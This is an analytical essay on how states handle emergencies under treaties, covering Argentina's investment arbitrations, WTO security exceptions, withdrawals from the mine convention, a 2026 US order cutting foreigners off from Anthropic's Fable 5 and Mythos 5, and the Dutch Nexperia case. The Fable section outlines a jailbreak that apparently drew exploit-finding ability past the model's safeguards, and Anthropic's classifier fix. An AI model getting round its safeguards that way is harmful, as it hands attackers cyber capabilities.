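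The defence also fails if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. This would have made Iceland's fallback argument in the Icesave case difficult. If a state had clearly promised to pay savers whenever a guarantee fund ran out of money, it would struggle to argue that it had not accepted the risk of an empty fund.

A state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to end or suspend the treaty itself. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties must not have foreseen the change, it must affect circumstances that were an essential basis for their consent, and it must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach. It must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object.

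Courts have applied this rule strictly. In 1973 the ICJ rejected Iceland's argument that changes in fishing had released it from an agreement to let the court hear disputes over its fishing limits. In the Danube case, it ruled that the end of communism and the project's declining profitability did not release Hungary. The European Court of Justice was more lenient in 1998, when it upheld the European Community's suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia, which had broken apart in a war. The court asked only whether the Community had made a manifest error in applying the rule.

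### Argentina before three tribunals

In the early 1990s Argentina fixed the peso at one US dollar and privatised its gas industry. To attract investors, it let gas companies calculate their tariffs in dollars and raise them every six months in line with American producer prices. Argentina suspended these increases as the economy weakened in 2000. By the end of 2001 the economy was close to collapse. More than half the population fell below the poverty line, and several presidents resigned in quick succession. In January 2002 an emergency law converted the dollar tariffs into pesos at the old rate, just as the peso was losing most of its value.

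Investors brought more than forty claims over Argentina's crisis measures. The three main rulings on its emergency defence concerned its 1991 investment treaty with the United States. Under Article XI, the treaty did not bar measures "necessary for" maintaining public order or protecting a state's own essential security interests.

These cases were mostly about broken guarantees and less about whether foreigners fared worse than Argentines. CMS, an American company, owned almost 30% of a gas transport business. The tribunal that heard its claim found no discrimination, but warned that the longer Argentina renegotiated terms with other industries and not with gas transporters, the harder the difference in treatment would be to explain.

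CMS won 133.2 million dollars from Argentina in 2005. The tribunal accepted that the crisis was severe, but thought Argentina could have considered other policies, such as adopting the dollar or subsidising those affected. It also found that government policies had contributed substantially to the crisis, so it rejected the defence of necessity under customary law. It applied the same conditions to Article XI of the treaty and rejected that defence too. It reasoned that a treaty meant to protect investors in hard times should still bind the state unless the crisis comes close to total collapse. The tribunal thought Argentina would have owed compensation even if its defence had succeeded.

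The tribunal in the LG&E case reached a different conclusion in October 2006. LG&E was an American energy company with shares in Argentine gas distributors. The tribunal excused Argentina for the period between 1 December 2001 and 26 April 2003, nearly 17 months. It started with Article XI and found that an economic collapse could threaten a state as seriously as an invasion. It acknowledged that Argentina could have designed its recovery plan in various ways, but found that the plan had to cover the whole economy, including utility tariffs. The tribunal also required the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, and found that they had not proved it.

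LG&E had to bear its losses from those 17 months. But Argentina had broken its guarantees before that period and did not restore them afterwards, so it still had to pay more than 50 million dollars, according to IAReporter's *Looking Back*.

In 2008 Argentina did even better against Continental Casualty, an American insurer. Continental's Argentine subsidiary had put money into dollar assets to protect itself against a devaluation. The government then restricted transfers abroad, turned dollar deposits into pesos and defaulted on its debts. The tribunal did not require total collapse before a state could invoke an emergency, since by then there would be nothing left to protect. It also gave Argentina a significant margin of judgement, writing that "a time of grave crisis is not a time for nice judgments". The EFTA Court made a similar remark about discretion in the Icesave case, but in Continental's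 case the discretion affected the result.

The Continental tribunal took its test of necessity from trade law. IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2011) explains that a measure could be "necessary" without being indispensable. The tribunal weighed the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributed to it, and its effect on international commerce. It then asked whether Argentina had a reasonable alternative that would have protected the country equally well without an undue burden.

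All but one of the contested measures passed this test. The exception was a December 2004 offer to exchange certain treasury bills, made when Argentina's finances were already returning to normal. Holders who accepted had to take large losses and give up their legal rights, including those under the treaty. Continental received 2.8 million dollars plus interest for this measure. The same case summary lists its claimed losses as 46.4 million dollars, but Vis-Dunbar (2008), in *Continental Casualty Company v. the Argentine Republic*, reported that it had sought 112 million. So it recovered at most about 6% of its claim.

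### Why the same treaty gave different answers

The main disagreement was about how Article XI related to customary necessity. A measure covered by Article XI does not breach the treaty, while customary necessity excuses a breach. If a state had to satisfy every condition of customary necessity before it could use Article XI, the article would add almost nothing.

A three-member committee made this point in 2007, when Argentina asked it to annul the CMS award. Its members included James Crawford, who had led the Commission's work on the final version of the 2001 rules. The committee found that the tribunal had made two manifest errors of law by equating Article XI with customary necessity and by not examining the article's own conditions. It added that no compensation would be due for any period in which Article XI applied.

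But the committee could not correct these errors. ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, allows annulment only on limited grounds, such as a tribunal's manifest excess of its powers. The committee decided that the tribunal had applied Article XI, even though it had done so badly. It annulled a separate finding about Argentina's contractual commitments, according to IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), but CMS kept its award of 133.2 million dollars.

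In 2010, however, other committees annulled two awards against Argentina. Enron and Sempra, two more American energy investors, had won these awards in 2007 after tribunals rejected Argentina's emergency defences. Mahla reports in a note on the Sempra decision that the committee found a fundamental error in identifying and applying the law, which amounted to a manifest excess of powers. Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* contrasts this with the CMS committee's approach, under which even a very serious legal error was not a ground for annulment. Argentina's liability therefore depended partly on which committee reviewed the award.

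| Case | Was Argentina excused? | Award, million dollars | Outcome on annulment |
|---|---|---:|---|
| CMS, 2005 | No | 133.2 | Sum upheld despite errors of law |
| LG&E, 2006 | For nearly 17 months | More than 50 | No decision |
| Enron, 2007 | No | 106.2 | Annulled |
| Sempra, 2007 | No | 128.3 | Annulled |
| Continental Casualty, 2008 | Yes, except for one measure | 2.8 | Both sides' requests rejected |

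The choice of arbitrators probably mattered too. Francisco Orrego Vicuña chaired the tribunals in CMS, Enron and Sempra, all of which rejected the defence. Giorgio Sacerdoti, who chaired the Continental tribunal, was also a member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which may explain why the tribunal turned to trade law. But the choice of arbitrators can't fully explain the split, because Francisco Rezek sat on both the CMS and LG&E tribunals and joined both of their conflicting decisions. Reinisch (2006), in *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, asked whether the split between those two tribunals had been necessary. No tribunal had to follow another's decision, and no appeal court could reconcile conflicting ones.

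Some of the differences between the rulings were better justified. Argentina had given the gas investors specific guarantees to persuade them to invest, whereas Continental complained mainly about currency and debt measures that affected the whole population. It is reasonable to give a government more freedom over its currency than over a tariff formula it used to attract particular investors. But this does not explain why CMS and LG&E, which had very similar guarantees, received different rulings.

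Under Article IV(3) of the treaty, a government that took measures to deal with losses from a war or national emergency had to treat the other country's investors no worse than its own. The CMS tribunal regarded this as a minimum standard of treatment in an emergency. A treaty can therefore let a government suspend a guarantee for everyone while still requiring it to treat foreigners equally. To make this reliable, the drafters would have to state that the emergency exception does not override the equality rule. Article XI, the emergency exception in this treaty, did not include such a statement.

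The wording of such clauses will also matter for technology companies. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, count more than 2,500 treaties that protect foreign investors. Few technology companies have used them so far, though some have challenged states that excluded them on national security grounds. The concluded technology cases have had mixed results.

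### Who judges a state's security?

Argentina also argued that Article XI was self-judging, meaning a tribunal could ask only whether the government had acted in good faith. All three tribunals rejected this. The LG&E tribunal relied on evidence of what the two countries had understood when they signed the treaty in 1991. The CMS tribunal relied on the wording, which covered "necessary" measures, not measures a government considered necessary.

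The main security exception in trade law is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in situations involving nuclear materials, arms and military supplies, or "war or other emergency in international relations".

Governments have long argued that this leaves the decision to them. In 1949 the other GATT members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export controls, after a debate in which one delegate said that each country must be the final judge of its own security. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) argues that GATT members and later trade adjudicators have not given sound legal reasons for their treatment of export controls and have deliberately left the question vague.

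In 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel finally interpreted the exception. Since 2016, Russia had restricted road and rail freight crossing its territory from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia claimed that the panel had no power to review its security measures. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the exception was self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it decides whether it applies.

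The panel decided that it could review part of the claim, including whether a war or other emergency exists, because that is a matter of fact. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not count as emergencies. The state may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they are genuine. The less the emergency resembles an armed conflict, the more the state must explain. The state also decides which measures are necessary, although the panel can reject a measure that could not plausibly protect those interests.

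Russia won under this test because its relations with Ukraine had involved armed conflict since 2014 and its transit restrictions were plausibly connected to the border between them. Russia had done much to create that emergency, but the panel held that responsibility for the conflict was irrelevant. Under the customary law of necessity, a state that has contributed substantially to an emergency cannot use the defence.

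The United States lost under a similar test in December 2022. In 2018 it had imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that imports were weakening industries it needed for national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought separate complaints. The panels held that an emergency in international relations had to be comparable in gravity to a war, and that global excess production of steel and aluminium did not meet that standard.

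These rulings limit the exception, but a government in a serious international crisis can still choose almost any plausible measure. In other situations, particularly those involving technology with both civilian and military uses, the result is hard to predict. China complained in 2022 about American export controls on advanced chips, but the dispute has not gone to a panel. Jaffe considers it a close call whether the controls breach trade rules and whether Article XXI would excuse them. The United States could try to defend its June 2026 order on AI models under a similar exception in the WTO's agreement on services.

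### An appeal that nobody can hear

The steel rulings have had no legal effect. The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, and the United States blocked new appointments until too few members remained in December 2019. A panel report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and the United States appealed the steel rulings in January 2023. It also made clear that it did not intend to remove the tariffs.

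The complaining countries therefore cannot use the steel rulings to get the WTO's permission to retaliate. They can still act on their own, but then they risk breaking trade rules themselves. The European Union, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

An agreement that relies on a tribunal to judge security claims therefore has to protect that tribunal from the states it may rule against. The agreement could, for example, let a ruling take effect automatically if no appeal judges are available.

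### The exception for financial regulation

The WTO's agreement on services has a separate exception for financial regulation. A member may take measures "for prudential reasons", which include protecting depositors and keeping the financial system stable. It does not have to prove an emergency or show that it had no other option. But if a measure conflicts with the agreement, the member must not use it as a means of avoiding its commitments.

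Suppose Norvia, the fictional country used earlier, orders the local branch of a Sudrian bank to keep enough cash in Norvia to repay its depositors there. That is probably a prudential measure, because Norvia could not otherwise rely on getting the cash from Sudria in a crisis. If Norvia exempted a domestic bank with the same weaknesses, its claim that the order was prudential would be much less convincing.

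Panels have had little opportunity to draw that line. Panama challenged Argentina's stricter rules for certain financial services from countries that did not share tax information. In 2015 a panel ruled that a measure must be rationally connected to its prudential reason, and that Argentina had not shown such a connection. The following year the Appellate Body overturned the panel's findings of discrimination on other grounds, but confirmed that the exception can cover any kind of measure that affects financial services. Governments can meet this test more easily than a necessity test, and it may stay largely undeveloped without a regular appeals process.

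### Leaving the mine convention

An exit clause lets a state give up a promise without persuading a court that it has a good excuse. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines has such a clause, even though its members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use these weapons. Under Article 20, a member may withdraw by notifying the other members, the United Nations Secretary-General and the Security Council. It must fully explain its reasons, but no one has to approve them. The withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state that is engaged in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends.

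Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. All five cited the growing military threat from Russia, which had never joined the convention. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice. Because the five states followed the withdrawal procedure and were not at war, they owe no compensation for leaving.

The notice period gave other governments time to respond and kept the five states bound in the meantime. Leaving also did not immediately restore what they had given up. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining and would have to buy or make new ones. A country that left an AI agreement could probably act much faster if it still had its chips and models, so six months' notice might offer its neighbours less protection.

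Ukraine could not immediately leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, because its withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war with Russia ended. In July 2025 it instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation. The convention has no provision for suspension, and other members objected.

Ukraine could argue under general treaty law that circumstances have changed. It ratified the convention in 2005, nine years before Russia first seized its territory, and it did not cause the change by breaking the treaty. A full-scale invasion by a neighbour that still uses mines also makes the ban a much heavier burden. But it is hard to call the war an unforeseen change, because the drafters clearly foresaw that a member might be at war and want to leave, and they wrote a rule for that situation.

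Ukraine's legal case is therefore weak, despite the severity of its emergency. But no court has automatic jurisdiction to decide the question, and few governments would want to punish a country for how it defends itself against an invasion. The exit clause worked as intended for the five states at peace, but it did not stop Ukraine from declaring the convention suspended in wartime, when the drafters most wanted to keep members bound.

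## How have states treated foreigners in technological crises?

In two recent technological crises, governments acted against foreigners quickly and with little warning. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from two AI models made by Anthropic, and lifted the ban 18 days later. The order probably broke no trade treaty, because such treaties mostly protect foreign sellers, and the people it cut off were customers. In September 2025 the Netherlands took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. It suspended those powers after 50 days, but the Chinese owner still hasn't regained control. A binding investment treaty covers that dispute, though no tribunal has ruled on it.

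### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

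Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way to prompt the model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the information to the government, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports differing accounts of 12 June from the two sides. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

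The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

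On 26 June a second letter, which applied only to Mythos 5, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of "trusted partners", including their foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. American organisations already had Mythos 5 back, but Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign partners with the government.

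### How using a model became an export

The letter cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed on Mondaq (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation also lets the department require a particular company to get a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

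Neither power fits a hosted model easily. Fable's customers did not receive its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They sent requests to Anthropic's servers and got answers back. To call this an export, the government had to treat access to the model as a release of controlled technology.

US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in an office in California. Lawyers call this a deemed export. This is how an export rule could stop Anthropic's foreign engineers from using a model built by their own company.

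The claim that access counts as a release was new. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown inferred from the bill that lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

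The order was also unusually broad, because its licence requirement covered foreigners from every country, while the regulation on military intelligence concerns only particular countries. An essay in the Harvard Law Review pointed out that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. The essay also suggested that Anthropic could invoke the exemption in the export rules for software that is already widely available. This defence has some force for Fable 5, because if giving someone access to a model counts as releasing it, Anthropic had arguably released Fable to the public three days earlier.

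Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in an American court to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, which gave Legion most of what it wanted without a ruling on whether the directive had been lawful.

### How good were the government's reasons?

The government feared that a jailbreak could give attackers the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Mayer Brown doubted much of the legal reasoning but accepted that the public record gave some factual basis for the security concern.

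Hoefer (2026) made the best argument in the public debate for acting quickly, in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Hoefer argues that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

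Officials presented the measure as temporary. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read software and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. It said that if every such finding led to a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

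Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one working exploit, including Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models so others could check the claim, and the government did not publish a competing analysis.

Anthropic's tests were a strong argument against the controls if the government wanted to withhold abilities that adversaries could not get elsewhere, but they were largely irrelevant if it meant to control any model with a sensitive ability, regardless of what else was on the market. Hoefer drew this distinction three days after the order and noted that companies had no published standard showing which findings would lead to which restrictions.

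In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable refuse more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to future models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

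None of this explains why the order singled out foreigners, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Both accounts of 12 June suggest that officials first wanted the company to withdraw Fable altogether. Export law gave them a fast way to act against foreign users, and it was probably the most readily available legal power. If so, the order singled out foreigners mainly because officials used export law.

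As in Iceland's rescue, the emergency explains the government's first steps better than what followed. When it granted the exemption two weeks later, the government was deciding who should get Mythos 5 back first, and it chose American organisations. It may have found them easier to vet, and they protected systems that Americans depend on. But hospitals and banks in allied countries also needed to find their software flaws.

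### What the allies asked for

The order came three days before Group of Seven (G7) leaders met in Evian, France. Andrea Renda, a researcher in European AI policy, told Fortune (2026) that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset" at the differential treatment. In public, some objected more strongly than others.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had the mildest response. He said that nobody had done anything wrong and blamed overreliance on a few American models (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He said the mistake would be to accept the situation and not diversify.

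The European Commission came closer to the language of equal treatment. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, without citing a treaty, that emergency measures of this kind "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction but said it was good that American officials recognised how dangerous such models could be, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Other French politicians and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands went further. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for AI sovereignty from rival parties that agree on little else.

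At the G7 summit, the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter) reports that the partners could be countries or companies. Macron told the Americans that nobody would buy their AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) makes a similar argument, noting that the administration had made exporting American AI a priority.

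The Next Web (2026) reported on 25 June that the European Union had since held talks with the White House about access. It is hard to tell whether any of this hastened the end of the controls. The first exemption came on 26 June and covered only American organisations, which suggests that allied pressure was not the main influence. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the controls were being lifted, he credited work with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

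The allies wanted a place on the list of approved users. Such a place is weaker than a right to equal treatment, because the United States would decide who stayed on the list.

### Had the United States promised equal access?

Probably not. No tribunal has ruled on access to an AI model, so this answer is legal analysis based on the treaty texts.

The most relevant agreement is the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). It covers services that a company in one country supplies to customers in another, which fairly describes a hosted AI model. In the sectors it lists, each member also promises national treatment, which means treating foreign "services and service suppliers" no worse than its own. This promise doesn't cover foreign customers of a domestic supplier, such as a French hospital that uses Fable from Anthropic, an American company. The duty to treat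 all foreign countries alike also covers only services and their suppliers.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade forbids most bans on exporting goods, so a country cut off from American chips has a rule to cite, even if a security exception might defeat its claim. The services agreement has no general rule against export bans. Its negotiators mostly expected governments to block foreign services, and gave much less thought to governments stopping their own companies from selling services abroad.

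A foreign company that builds on Fable would have a better argument than an ordinary user. Suppose a Canadian firm uses Fable to review contracts for American clients and competes with a firm in Boston. An order that let only the Boston firm use Fable would make it harder for the Canadian firm to serve those clients. If the United States had promised equal treatment in that sector, Canada could complain on the firm's behalf. In June 2026, though, Anthropic's cutoff would have affected both firms equally, so Canada would have had to challenge the terms of the order instead of its effect.

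Article 19.4 of the North American trade agreement, known in Canada as CUSMA, bars a member from treating another member's digital products less favourably because of their origin. Appleton, in *The Off Switch*, considers a case in which Canada shuts down an American model on security grounds but lets a comparable Canadian one keep running. That would directly conflict with the article. The American order, however, withheld an American product from foreigners. The agreement therefore restricts Canada's power to block an American model but probably gives Canadians no right to keep using one.

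Even if a complainant found a promise that applied, the United States would invoke a security exception. The GATS exception has much the same wording as the one in the goods agreement. The United States would have difficulty showing that the discovery of a jailbreak met the standard that panels set for an emergency in the steel cases. It could point to hostile cyber operations by China or Russia, but would then have to explain how barring Canadians and other allies helped. CUSMA's looser exception covers measures that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and does not require an emergency.

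No government appears to have brought a formal complaint. The timetable alone would have discouraged one, because WTO rules make a government wait 20 days after requesting consultations before it can ask for a panel, even in urgent cases, and this order lasted 18 days. WTO rulings also generally require a member to change its future conduct but not to pay for past losses.

Global Trade Alert's *Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) recorded the order as a "certainly harmful" trade measure. This classification is economic, and a measure can harm foreigners without breaking a promise to them. The allies had relied on American openness, which no treaty clearly guaranteed. Negotiators who want equal access to AI models in a crisis would have to write it into an agreement.

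### The Dutch order against Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers need in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which makes it very hard for listed companies to get goods or technology subject to American export controls.

By June 2025 the Dutch government knew that the United States planned to extend such restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) describes a record of a conversation that month between the Dutch foreign ministry and American export officials. The record indicated that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption.

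On 30 September 2025, the day the American rule came out, the Dutch economics minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act. The 1952 act, which no minister had used before, gives ministers powers to keep goods available in wartime and similar emergencies. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for one year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The minister could also block or reverse company decisions, but ordinary production could continue.

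The Dutch government announced the order on 12 October. Its statement *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cited recent signs of serious governance failures that threatened to remove crucial technology from Europe. The government said the order was directed at one company, not at any country, and that those affected could challenge it in court. It later accused the company's chief executive of improperly transferring product assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity.

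A court also intervened. Nexperia itself asked the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, which handles disputes within companies, to investigate its management. On 7 October the chamber suspended Zhang and put all but one of the shares held by Wingtech's subsidiary under an administrator. The government says it had no part in that decision.

Whether this was discrimination against a Chinese owner depends on whether the minister would also have stopped a Dutch or American owner who moved the same equipment and know-how abroad. The conversation in June makes that harder to believe, because Chinese ownership exposed Nexperia to the American rule. But the chamber also found problems that did not depend on Zhang's nationality. In February 2026 it ordered a full investigation, citing a carelessly handled conflict of interest and signs that Zhang had changed strategy without internal consultation, as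 The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reported.

### China's reply and the suspension

The Dutch order was meant to secure Europe's supply of chips, but its first large effect was to interrupt that supply. China responded in October 2025 by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors from exporting certain parts. The ban hurt companies outside the dispute. Honda halted production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers.

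After Presidents Trump and Xi met in late October, China agreed to let exports resume. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year from 10 November. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November but did not revoke it. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described China's steps to restore supplies as a show of goodwill.

China's pressure therefore probably helped to remove the emergency measure, although the wider deal with the United States makes it unclear how much. Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because the court's measures stayed in force.

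### Claims in two countries, and a treaty in reserve

The companies have since taken their dispute to court in both countries. In May 2026 Wingtech disclosed that it had sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Guangdong under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies claim damages from anyone who helps carry out a foreign government's discriminatory measures. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion dollars. It has also asked the court to make the defendants get the Dutch minister's order revoked and the Amsterdam proceedings ended. If they can't, it wants Nexperia's subsidiaries transferred to it without payment.

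In August the Chinese court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment arm, according to Reuters' *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026). Nexperia then filed a 2 billion dollar claim in the Netherlands against Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's Chinese arm, and a Dutch court has granted it an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

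On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China, according to the state-run Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The officials whom the Dutch court appointed are now looking for investors who might buy a stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating Nexperia's Chinese operations, while the officials deny planning to divide the company.

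A tribunal under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands would be independent of both countries' courts. Wingtech reportedly gave notice of a claim in late 2025, which started a six-month waiting period. In May 2026 it put the damage to itself and its investors at more than $8 billion. In August it still said only that it might start treaty proceedings, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026).

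Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?* assesses three claims Wingtech could make. First, it could argue that the order amounted to expropriation, but it would have to show that it had lost substantially all control, and at the time of writing the minister had not yet blocked any relocation. Second, it could argue that using a wartime law in peacetime was unfair, though a tribunal would probably require blatant or malicious misuse. Third, it could argue that the order restricted transfers out of the Netherlands, a claim that might cover machinery as well as money.

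The treaty has no security exception, so the Netherlands would have to plead necessity. The government described the order as a way to prevent future shortages, which makes it harder to show that the danger was imminent. The Enterprise Chamber also acted within a week under ordinary company law, which suggests that the order was not the only way to protect Nexperia. The Netherlands could reply that it could not control whether anyone would go to that court or how the judges would respond.

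The court's involvement also makes damages harder to calculate. The lawyer Onno Hennis told a Dutch newspaper that Wingtech's losses might come more from the judges' measures than from the minister's order, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. The Netherlands would still bear some responsibility, because international law also holds a state responsible for what its courts do. But Wingtech would have to show that the judges had treated it wrongfully, which is harder than challenging a minister's use of a 1952 emergency law.

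### Why one dispute ended and the other did not

| | Fable and Mythos | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Order three days after release, lifted after 18 days | Months of preparation, order suspended after 50 days |
| Stated evidence | No details in the letter | General reasons in public, later examined in part by a court |
| Retaliation | None reported from allies | Chinese export ban within weeks |
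| Remedy | Access restored, no ruling on legality | Exports resumed, but control and damages still in dispute |

The nature of each problem explains the difference in speed better than retaliation does. China retaliated hard and is still in dispute with the Netherlands, while America's allies did little more than complain and the general public had Fable back within three weeks. Anthropic could retrain a classifier in days, and the government could test it. The Dutch were concerned about who controlled Nexperia, which no technical fix could settle.

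Because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, the order also cut off Fable's American customers, which gave the administration a domestic reason to restore access. Ireland had extended its bank guarantee to foreign-owned banks partly because they served Irish customers. Fable's foreign users may likewise have benefited because their interests overlapped with those of American users.

That protection was accidental. If AI companies learn to verify their users' nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners and leave Americans connected, and there would be much less pressure at home to lift it. Building these checks to comply with one order would make the next order easier to sustain.

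The Dutch government explained its order better than the American government did, and the order's targets could challenge it in court. But its published reasons were also general, and it took 12 days to announce the order. The Enterprise Chamber's findings concern how Zhang ran the company, so they support the government's account of the danger but do not settle whether the emergency law was the right response. Outsiders had to judge the American order with even less information, relying on Anthropic's statements and officials' remarks to reporters. The controls ended before a judge could ask the government for its evidence.

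## What makes states keep commitments that have become costly?

States keep costly commitments mainly when they expect to lose more from a collapse of cooperation than they would gain by breaking their word. Advice, money and clearer rules can prevent accidental breaches but do little to prevent deliberate ones. States comply with most treaties, but partly because many treaties require little and states tend to join the ones they expect to keep. A crisis can make a breach worth more to a state than the future cooperation it would destroy. An agreement may survive such a crisis if it lets a state temporarily suspend its obligations and accept a penalty. The penalty has to be large enough to deter states from suspending their obligations in ordinary years, but small enough that a state in trouble would still accept it.

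### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

The law scholar Andrew Guzman assumes that governments are selfish and have no special attachment to international law, yet he expects them to obey much of it. Thompson, discussing Guzman's book *How International Law Works*, describes three motives for this. A state fears that if it stops cooperating, others will stop too (reciprocity) or punish it (retaliation). It also cares about its reputation, because it will need partners again. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2008) explains that a good reputation is valuable because it lets a state make promises that others believe.

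Reciprocity and retaliation work best between two states. If one of a hundred parties to a pollution treaty cheats, the others can hardly respond by polluting more, since they would mostly hurt each other. In Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a reader who otherwise admired Guzman's book doubted that reciprocity, retaliation or reputation explained compliance with the treaty that set up the court.

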